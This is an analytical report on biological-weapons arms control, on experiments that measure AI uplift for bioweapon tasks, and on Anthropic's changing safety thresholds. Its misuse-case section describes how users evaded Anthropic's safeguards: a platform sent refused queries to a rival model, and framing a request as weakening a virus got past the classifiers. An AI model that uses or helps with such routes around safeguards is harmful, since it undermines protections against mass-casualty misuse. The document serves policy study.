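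The United States suspected a leak but could not prove it, and some well-informed people accepted the Soviet account. Meselson found it plausible in the 1980s, then led the investigation in the 1990s that traced the deaths to the military site. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, thirteen years after the accident.

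Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated to the United States, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed Nixon's renunciation was a trick. The Americans had in fact closed their programme, but had set up no inspections that might have persuaded anyone in Moscow. This does not make the 1969 decision a mistake, because keeping the arsenal might well have changed nothing. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and the United States had an arsenal for much of that time. But a government can use the test only to judge whether its own promise is worth keeping, and a promise that passes easily can still do nothing to restrain anyone else.

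### Why states withdrew their reservations

A state that has promised never to possess biological weapons can hardly claim a right to use them in retaliation. Zanders gives this contradiction as the reason most governments withdrew their Geneva reservations. Ireland gave up its 1930 reservations with effect from 10 February 1972, two months before the Convention opened for signature, according to a notice in the United Nations Treaty Series (1972). Australia followed in 1986, France in 1996 and Russia in 2001.

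The most instructive case is Britain, which on 27 September 1991 withdrew the part of its reservation that preserved a right to retaliate in kind against a biological attack, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1991). Pasechnik had told British intelligence about the Soviet programme two years earlier, so Britain gave up its compliance condition when it had better evidence than almost anyone that another party was cheating. It had abandoned its own offensive programme decades before and had nuclear weapons, so it had neither the means nor the wish to exercise the right it gave up.

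NTI listed 23 countries as still holding reservations to the Protocol when it stopped updating its page in April 2026. They include China, India, both Koreas, Israel and the United States, whose reservation covers only chemical weapons. All 23 except Israel and Syria belong to the Convention, so even if any of the others still have a right to use biological weapons, they have promised not to possess them.

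### The verification talks, from 2001 to 2026

In 1995 the Convention's members began negotiating a protocol to add the missing checks. The draft would have required them to declare their most relevant facilities, receive visits from a new international organisation, and accept investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheater but would expose the secrets of companies and of the country's biodefence programme. Members also disagreed on other issues, notably export controls, which some developing countries considered discriminatory. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned without agreement.

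The American objection had some force, because a factory can use the same fermentation tanks for a vaccine or a weapon, and a visit that found nothing might give false comfort. But supporters of the draft wanted it to make a hidden programme more expensive and riskier to run, and didn't expect it to provide certainty. The convention's members got nothing in place of the draft.

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on seven subjects, including compliance and verification. According to a feature in Arms Control Today (2024), members returned to the subject partly because Russia had accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons activity in 2022. The Security Council rejected Russia's case.

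The Biological Weapons Convention's working group held its ninth session in August 2026. Its chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened by citing reports that people had used artificial intelligence to design viruses not previously seen in nature. CBW Events describes the negotiations in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The group works by consensus, so any delegation can block the result, and Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned references to "legally-binding" measures, and India wanted any verification arrangements to apply equally to every member. Members also remained divided over transfers of biological materials and equipment, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Some wanted easier access for peaceful work, while others wanted to keep the right to refuse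 exports that might contribute to a weapon.

By the end of August, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft report, either formally or in informal talks, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Agreement is less close than that figure suggests, because delegates have accepted each paragraph on the condition that they accept the whole report. If the report fails, none of them is held to any part of it. The verification passages mostly set out what a further working group would discuss, and members still disagree about whether anything it proposed could be binding. Even complete success at the last session, on 7–11 December, would therefore not start any inspections. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process could implode.

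### What a compliance condition is worth without verification

A compliance condition is only useful if someone can tell when the other side has violated its commitment. The Geneva reservations depended on the use of weapons in war, which can be noticed because it makes people ill, although an attacker can sometimes pass off an outbreak as natural. Since 1987 the UN Secretary-General has also had a mechanism for investigating alleged use. Possession is much easier to hide, as the Soviet Union showed.

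Suppose members of the Convention had kept a right to build biological weapons if another member did so. This would not have deterred the Soviet Union, which expected to keep its programme secret. After Sverdlovsk, the United States, with a suspicion but no proof, would have had to choose between rearming on a guess and doing nothing. Alibek and his colleagues, who thought the Americans were cheating, could have regarded their own work as lawful. Russia could have cited its 2022 accusations to justify a new programme. When nobody can establish compliance, the condition does little to protect honest states and gives an excuse to any state that wants to break its promise. An AI company's competitor clause carries the same danger if the company cannot find out what safeguards its rivals have.

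A condition that reserves the right to retaliate can still persuade a cautious government to sign. It may well have done so in 1925, when the members had just fought a war with gas and few would have given up that right. The result was a widely accepted rule against use, on which later governments built the Convention, but also decades of lawful stockpiling.

The Convention also has a better record than the Soviet case alone would suggest. Biological weapons have not become widespread in the half-century since it came into force, and CBW Events gives the treaty much of the credit. Without inspections, nobody can rule out the simpler explanation that most governments never wanted the weapons. For those governments, the promise passes the 1969 test, and a compliance condition would have added nothing.

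## Experiments on whether AI helps people make biological weapons

An AI developer that promises stronger safeguards once its models can help people make biological weapons has to find out how much they help. Researchers call this help uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when using an AI system, compared with using other resources such as web searches. They cannot test uplift by having people make a real weapon, so they study parts of the problem. A person who wanted to start an epidemic would need accurate information, a workable plan, materials and equipment, successful laboratory work, and a way to produce and spread the pathogen. A model might help a great deal with the information and the plan but hardly at all with the rest.

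### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest study of laboratory work, which took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Most participants were undergraduates, and half were from biological fields. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

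The five tasks resembled stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but involved a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to choose what they needed from an inventory that also listed irrelevant items. The model group used models with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

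Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, which was whether a participant finished three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models finished all three tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6 percent).

The other results were somewhat more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them.

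The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, was one of the trial's two funders. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The researchers registered the main measure in advance, which left them little room to choose a more favorable one later. They made the criterion for success on the virus task easier to meet after the trial ended, but before they knew who had been in which group.

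### How much the result rules out

The main comparison includes nine successes. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

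A short calculation shows how large the trial would have needed to be. Suppose that models truly double the success rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, and that researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting this with a conventional two-sided test at the 5 percent level. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868] ÷ (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 320

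The first bracket comes from the chosen error rates, the second measures the random variation in the two groups, and the divisor is the square of the difference to be detected. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement. It would need about 250 people per group. With 76 or 77 per group, even that test had only about a 40 percent chance of detecting a true doubling. Hong and colleagues calculated a similar chance, 36 percent, of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

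The test had less statistical power than planned. The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder for novices than the experts they consulted had thought.

The researchers then combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 percent probability of at least some benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a preregistered one, and the interval includes the possibility of no benefit. The results do make a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase per task, unlikely for these novices using mid-2025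 models.

Small gains could still compound over a long project. If AI access multiplied the probability of passing each of three successive steps by 1.42, and the steps were independent, the probability of passing all three would nearly triple. The trial showed no sign of compounding, since the same statistical model estimated an improvement of 1.32 times for the core sequence. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have failed to detect it.

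A threshold like Karnofsky's also depends on a novice's overall chance of success, which a ratio does not give. In his worked example, the trigger is a 10 percent chance. Four successes in 77 are consistent with a true rate of about 2 to 13 percent. The tasks were easier than a real attempt, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to join the stages into one project. But the participants had only eight weeks of half-days, while Karnofsky's imagined attacker has six months. On balance, the trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 were below his threshold, but it could not have distinguished a model just below the threshold from one just above it.

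### Bad advice or lack of practice

How long the result stays relevant depends on why the models did not help more. Sandbrink had left open whether written advice could replace tacit knowledge. Better chatbots might change little if the novices were stopped by a lack of hands-on skill, but if wrong answers stopped them, the result becomes less relevant with each more accurate model.

Some of the trial's evidence suggests that tacit knowledge mattered. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. Participants with access to models lost confidence in them over the weeks, while participants without access became more confident that models would have helped.

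But more than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, a task that specialists had expected to depend heavily on practised technique. The novices struggled more with assembling DNA, where models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026), Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, described models giving answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". A beginner is unlikely to notice such errors.

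Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' transcripts for RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. They found that the models had often given incorrect advice and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice, so relying on the 2025 result for current models is risky. But nobody tested the better advice in the laboratory, so the finding does not establish that a novice with a 2026 model would succeed.

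Jia and colleagues (2026), also at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. Drawing on some sixty years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so attackers' inexperience offers little protection. They may be right about which skills the route requires, but experienced scientists are less reliable judges of how hard those skills are for a beginner. The trial's planners, for example, expected nearly three times as many internet-only participants to finish as actually did.

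### Questions and tasks on a computer

Models do much better on written tests. The best-known is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. About three dozen leading virologists averaged roughly 22 percent on portions of it. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of the experts on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). By May 2026 the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent, which the Hindustan Times article describes as level with teams of top virologists.

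These scores measure a model's knowledge, which is the first requirement for an attack. A novice using a high-scoring model could still fail at every later stage. The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material, as the AI company Reflection notes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection tested its Beam model only on questions that don't require images, which excluded 172 of the 279 questions in the version it used. Text-only scores are therefore not comparable to scores on the full test.

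Giving novices the models and letting them work comes closer to real use. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight sets of computer-based problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific training and programming experience, worked on longer coding problems, either with models or with only the internet.

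Novices' adjusted accuracy rose from about 5 percent without models to a little over 17 percent with them, or roughly three and a half times. The headline figure, 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference if read as a ratio of scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 percent with models and 5.1 percent without, while experts averaged 22.2 percent. The comparison with experts may favor the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

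Novices with AI did no better on one long virology problem, for which the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the hardest part, finding the right source. If so, much of the benefit on the other tests may have come from models gathering scattered knowledge, as Sandbrink predicted. On many of the tests, models alone outscored the novices using them, so novices would often have done better by copying the models' answers than by trying to improve them.

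Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 percent of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly impede misuse. Participants not mentioning a problem is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially when at least one of the tests avoids openly dangerous content. A safeguard that lets a general troubleshooting question through may still block a request for help with a weapon.

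The participants used much the same generation of models as those in the laboratory trial, so the models' age cannot explain why they helped greatly with computer-based tasks but made no clear difference to laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)*, a review of the field, likewise concludes that uplift is probably much greater in digital work than in physical work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the replies. Hong and colleagues found no such pattern, but they could look for it only in the cell-growing task and had excluded anyone with substantial laboratory experience.

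They also cite the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert survey of the research, among the works that treat the step from good answers to good laboratory results as understudied. Epoch AI, a research institute, similarly did not consider the companies' own tests strong evidence that amateurs could build a weapon with a model's help, largely because such tests reveal only a limited amount. It added that the tests arguably miss important physical obstacles, though it was unsure how much weight that objection deserves. It still thought the tests made the danger plausible, and that Anthropic's precautions in 2025 were largely justified.

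### Planning trials by the developers

Developers have themselves tested whether AI helps with planning, the stage between knowledge and laboratory work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials that compare people who have only the internet with people who can also use Claude. In the trial Anthropic reported when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and specialists graded the plans. Participants with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, and those with only the internet averaged 25 percent. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model with stricter safeguards.

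Planning trials of this kind have been very small. Zhang and colleagues put earlier uplift studies at around 8 to 10 participants, so a few able or hard-working people can shift the average considerably. The more serious limitation is that participants only produced written plans. Graders can mark down a plan with an obvious gap, but they cannot tell whether its author could have obtained the materials or made any step work. The laboratory trial gives a reason to doubt that a good plan would lead to success in practice, since its participants also received advice that looked convincing in writing.

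Reflection ran a planning trial comparing its 2026 model, Beam, with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot whose weights anyone can download, and found no statistically significant difference. This comparison addresses marginal risk, but it does not show how much either model would help compared with the internet alone, and the trial was small enough that it could have missed a real difference. Participants did no laboratory work, and Reflection's laboratory trials were still at an early stage when it published the *Beam Model Technical Report* in November 2026. No completed laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published by then.

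### What experts expect to follow

None of these experiments measures the outcome that matters most, which is whether more people die in epidemics. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, therefore asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with good general track records to estimate the risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports their estimates of the yearly risk, as of 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

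The median expert put the annual risk of such an epidemic at 0.3 percent. The researchers then asked participants to suppose that models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and the median rose to 1.5 percent. Over a decade, these rates would give about a 3 percent and a 14 percent chance of at least one such epidemic. When participants also supposed that suppliers had to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and that developers kept their models private and protected them against jailbreaks, the median fell back to 0.4 percent. So the experts expected these measures by governments and companies to remove most of the added risk.

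The Hindustan Times reports that models have now reached the level of top virology teams. This does not establish that the risk is now 1.5 percent, because the higher estimate assumed other abilities as well, and experts imagining a world with such models may also have imagined cheaper equipment and more skilled people. The estimates are also judgements about something that has never happened in the form described, so they can't be checked against a past record.

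The laboratory trial provided a rare partial check on forecasts. Before its results were known, specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the model group would finish the core tasks. Both figures were far too high. The superforecasters came closer than the experts in biosecurity and virology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (2026). After seeing the results and one another's forecasts, most respondents slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, and the estimates moved closer together.

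The institute then asked respondents what it would mean if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They evidently regard laboratory skill as one obstacle among several. Lack of motive is another. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), David Manheim, who heads a research organisation concerned with long-term risks, said that terrorism is rare because most people do not want to commit it, and few would-be terrorists have the necessary skill. No trial with paid volunteers can measure how many people would attempt an attack if the skill became easier to get.

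### What Anthropic saw scientists doing

The experiments mostly concern novices, but a developer can also observe how trained people use its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists, or services acting for them, got around the company's ban on use from certain countries. Anthropic withheld the names, institutions and countries, and did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

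In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity, and planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists. When Claude refused a question, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

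The second scientist spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited this work to two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimated that the help was mostly clerical.

The classifiers stopped little of the work in the other three cases, although newspapers reported that Anthropic had blocked the scientists. In about an hour, one customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on how the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two other researchers used Claude to redesign toxins or venom compounds, for what they described as largely medical purposes. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons capable of mass casualties, so they let most of this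 work through. The company concluded that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users.

These cases are a selection. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company said its findings were evidence that researchers tied to such states evade its controls to do work with possible military uses, but not evidence of an imminent threat made worse by Claude.

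Two outside specialists read the report before publication, according to Volz's *New York Times* article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026). Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, believed "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" were at work. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thought the cases supported fears that people with bad intentions were using AI covertly. Weber's description goes further than Anthropic's. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, told Volz that the company did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon.

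Reading a report in advance also doesn't verify the conversations behind it, and Volz mentions no independent confirmation. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic keeps making claims nobody can verify. The complaint is fair where the public is concerned, because an outside biologist cannot judge how dangerous the work was without a name, a country or a research plan. Anthropic had reasons for leaving out these details, since naming scientists who may have done nothing wrong could harm them. Governments and other AI companies are better able to check the claims, because Anthropic shared some of its findings with them and they can compare these with their own records.

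Uplift would be hard to measure even with the full transcripts. The scientists already had training, colleagues and in some cases access to high-security laboratories, and no similar group did the same work without Claude. The grant application that took an hour might otherwise have taken a few weeks, or a different model might have written it just as quickly.

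## Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic had to write its biological thresholds and judge whether its models had crossed them while the evidence on uplift was still unsettled. Between September 2023 and July 2026 it published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and in each it promised stronger safeguards for models that could give serious help with a biological weapon. But it changed how it described that help several times, and in February 2026 it dropped its general commitment to stop work if its safeguards fell short.

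### The duty to pause

In the 2023 version, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models it already had, and the stricter ASL-3 applied to more capable ones, including any that could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined because it could not yet say what models several generations away would need. But according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

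In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic says it had promised to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same.

Anthropic loosened its rules for testing long before it loosened its duty to pause. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer it had promised. Version 2.0 of the policy, which took effect that month, doubled the interval between full rounds of testing to six months. It also dropped the buffer, which had been in place for thirteen months, because Anthropic judged that the science could not yet support a precise figure.

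Under version 2.0, Anthropic also had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold, instead of relying on tests fixed in advance. In March 2025, version 2.1 added a higher threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below.

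The main promise stayed in place throughout. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

### The ASL-3 safeguards

The new burden of proof mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. After its planning trial, the company could not rule out that the model had reached the ASL-3 threshold, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It never established that the model had reached the threshold. If the rule had required proof of danger first, Anthropic might have released the model with the old safeguards on the same evidence.

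Anthropic had published its plans for these safeguards in October 2024. The plans put four layers between a user and dangerous advice. Access controls determine how strict the other layers are for each kind of customer, so that a vetted partner can get an exemption. Classifiers update a risk score as the words of an answer appear. Slower monitors examine conversations afterwards. In one version of this design, a model that uses little compute scans everything and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model. In the last layer, staff retrain the classifiers against new jailbreaks found by the monitors or paid outside testers.

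A separate set of measures protects the weights. Anthropic planned to require more than one person's approval for access to them, make that access temporary, and plant fake weights as bait for intruders. In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic listed classifiers, later monitoring, access controls, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and security for the weights among the protections on its ASL-3 models.

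Anthropic narrowed its security standard just as the standard came into force. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it had to protect against. Version 2.2, of 14 May 2025, excluded all insiders who were sophisticated or had been compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the danger at this threshold came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said that a jailbreak that worked on every question was more likely to lead to such use than a theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. The argument is reasonable for a threshold about novices, but outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had corrected a mistake or had found the original standard too hard to meet in time.

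Anthropic judged that the prospect of ASL-3 had worked as its policy intended. The company built more accurate classifiers because it needed them to comply, and it found the whole standard affordable. Some other developers then added classifiers for biological weapons too. Anthropic was assessing its own policy, but a company has an obvious reason to finish a safeguard when a launch depends on it.

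### Version 3.0

Anthropic published a complete rewrite of its policy on 24 February 2026. One reason it gave was that the results of its biology tests were uncertain. The laboratory trial with novices had not resolved this, partly because stronger models were available before the trial's results were. Because the company was unsure, it could not make a strong public case that others should act. It also cited a political climate that favoured competitiveness over regulation, and the concern that one company might be unable to build the higher-level safeguards alone.

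Anthropic acknowledged that it could have kept the old structure and defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy. It thought this would betray the policy's purpose, so it chose to restructure openly before it reached those levels. This defence is fair, because a duty that looked strict but was easy to meet would have misled more people than an announced retreat.

The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The plans are what the company expects to do regardless of what others do. The recommendations describe what would keep catastrophic risk low if every leading developer followed them, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasoned that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The only remaining duty to delay is in an appendix and depends on competitors.

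One of the two kinds of public document Anthropic added is the Risk Report, which it must publish every three to six months. In each report, the company estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards, states whether it believes it has crossed its thresholds, and explains why the benefits justify going ahead. The reports can cover models that the public cannot use. The August 2026 report covered an internal "Model 2" that seemed more powerful than the company's best released model and that Anthropic did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

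Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the risk is acceptable. A stricter procedure applies when Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint most of the directors, must then approve the report, and Anthropic must publish what it knows about rivals' safeguards and what it has done to press for regulation. METR's 2023 template for an exception also required developers to notify the state authorities.

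The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals that Anthropic grades publicly. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers that did at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with reward schemes it had run between April and September. A nonbinding goal can evidently produce useful work, but Anthropic chose this one and graded the result itself, and missing it would not have delayed a release.

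### The two present thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest version. It has two thresholds for biological weapons, and both also cover chemical weapons. For each threshold, the company's plan differs from its recommendation.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
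| Non-novel weapons: the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to deploy it | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, with classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it used | Make a strong argument that neither use of its products nor theft of its weights will make individuals and fairly small teams significantly likelier to cause catastrophic harm |
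| Novel weapons: the model can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons with potential for catastrophic harm | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, covering the likeliest routes to such weapons; identify the most worrying routes and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make a similar argument about threat actors in general, to a standard that holds even against well-funded and well-staffed ones, probably with security close to RAND's level SL4 |

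Anthropic says a model stands in for an expert if a well-resourced team could use it to take a weapon from design to release, including any testing and formulation needed, and would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Its example of such a team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top universities. The comparison is with the same team using nothing better than the best AI of 2023. Anthropic defines catastrophic harm as consequences at least comparable to those of Covid-19.

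Anthropic's plan for non-novel weapons nearly matches its recommendation for the industry. The company expects to keep meeting that recommendation but will not guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. The gap is much larger for novel weapons, because the plan does not commit Anthropic to reaching SL4, the second-highest of five security levels in RAND's scheme. Anthropic could therefore cross the novel-weapons threshold and do everything it had planned, yet still fall short of what it thinks the industry needs. It would have to discuss the shortfall in a Risk Report.

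The plans are also less firm than they look in the table. In a footnote, Anthropic describes them as a summary of commitments made elsewhere. Under the section on Risk Reports, the company will either keep its safeguards in line with what it has reported or record any noteworthy changes. It also "should make a strong attempt" to stop lasting changes from raising the risk significantly. Anthropic therefore has a clear duty to disclose any weakening of a biological safeguard, but a less definite duty not to weaken it. Neither duty has a competitor clause, so a rival's bad behaviour would not release the company from them.

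### How version 3.3 changed the novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic rewrote the novel-weapons threshold on 26 May 2026. Under the February wording, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help threat actors" (for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing) create or obtain and deploy weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19. To cross it since May, a model must be able to replace a specialist whom such a team could not easily recruit.

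This change increased the amount of help a model must provide to meet the threshold. A model that saved an expert team several months on a dangerous project might well have given the team significant help, but it would not have replaced a world-leading specialist. Anthropic also explicitly required that the weapon's development be novel, a condition that had previously appeared only in the threshold's title.

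Other changes made the threshold easier to reach. The weapon now only has to threaten damage comparable to that of Covid-19, where before it had to threaten far more. The team can also have more money than before, so the model has to contribute less. And the comparison is with the AI of 2023, so a developer cannot argue that its new model adds little to last year's. Without a fixed baseline, a series of small improvements could take models past the threshold without any single model appearing to cross it.

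Anthropic's one-line explanation was that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of companies' terms, Anthropic called the change a clarification and not a substantive revision in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, its report on that model's abilities and risks. That description is hard to accept, because a model could meet either wording of the threshold without meeting the other.

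There was still a good case for rewriting the old wording. "Significantly help" is so vague that two careful evaluators could disagree about almost any capable model. It is still hard to test whether a model can do the work of a particular kind of specialist, but evaluators can at least compare its answers with the specialists' own. They would have had more trouble showing that a weapon nobody had built would be far worse than Covid-19.

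The revision is troubling because of its timing. Two weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold, but also reported that the model, without its safeguards, could give significant uplift to well-resourced threat actors.

That finding would have met the February definition's requirement about help almost word for word. Anthropic could have judged the threshold "not crossed" only by arguing that the help did not extend to weapons far more damaging than Covid-19. It may have had good evidence for that, so it might have reached the same judgement under the old wording, but the judgement would have been considerably harder to defend. Under the May wording, the company could accept that the help was significant and argue that the model still did not replace a specialist.

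Anthropic had probably seen some test results for Mythos 5 by 26 May, since it published its full assessment two weeks later, but this does not establish that it changed the threshold because of them. Crossing the threshold would have required less of the company than under the old policy, because the required response was wider classifier coverage and advice to policymakers, with no pause. The greater harm might have been to its reputation, since Anthropic would have had to state whether it met its own recommendation for such models, including the demanding level of security. Anthropic could remove most of the doubt by publishing its judgements under both wordings side by side. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the updated threshold, but it was issued in August, two months after the model's release.

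The distinction matters in practice because the misuse cases of September 2026 involved trained scientists, the kind of user the plan for novel weapons is aimed at. That plan's protections cover a wider range of uses. Anthropic decided on stricter vetting after seeing how these scientists used its models, which suggests that a developer should widen its safeguards without waiting to judge whether a threshold has been crossed.

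### Appendix A and the remaining promises to delay

Appendix A to the policy contains three promises that depend on competitors. Two require Anthropic to delay development and deployment in certain circumstances, but only for models it calls "highly capable".

One commitment applies if Anthropic has built a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it does. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The other applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can assess it, and delay until it can.

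A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The definition does not include biological ability. In version 3.4, Anthropic considers the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, meaning that the company observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

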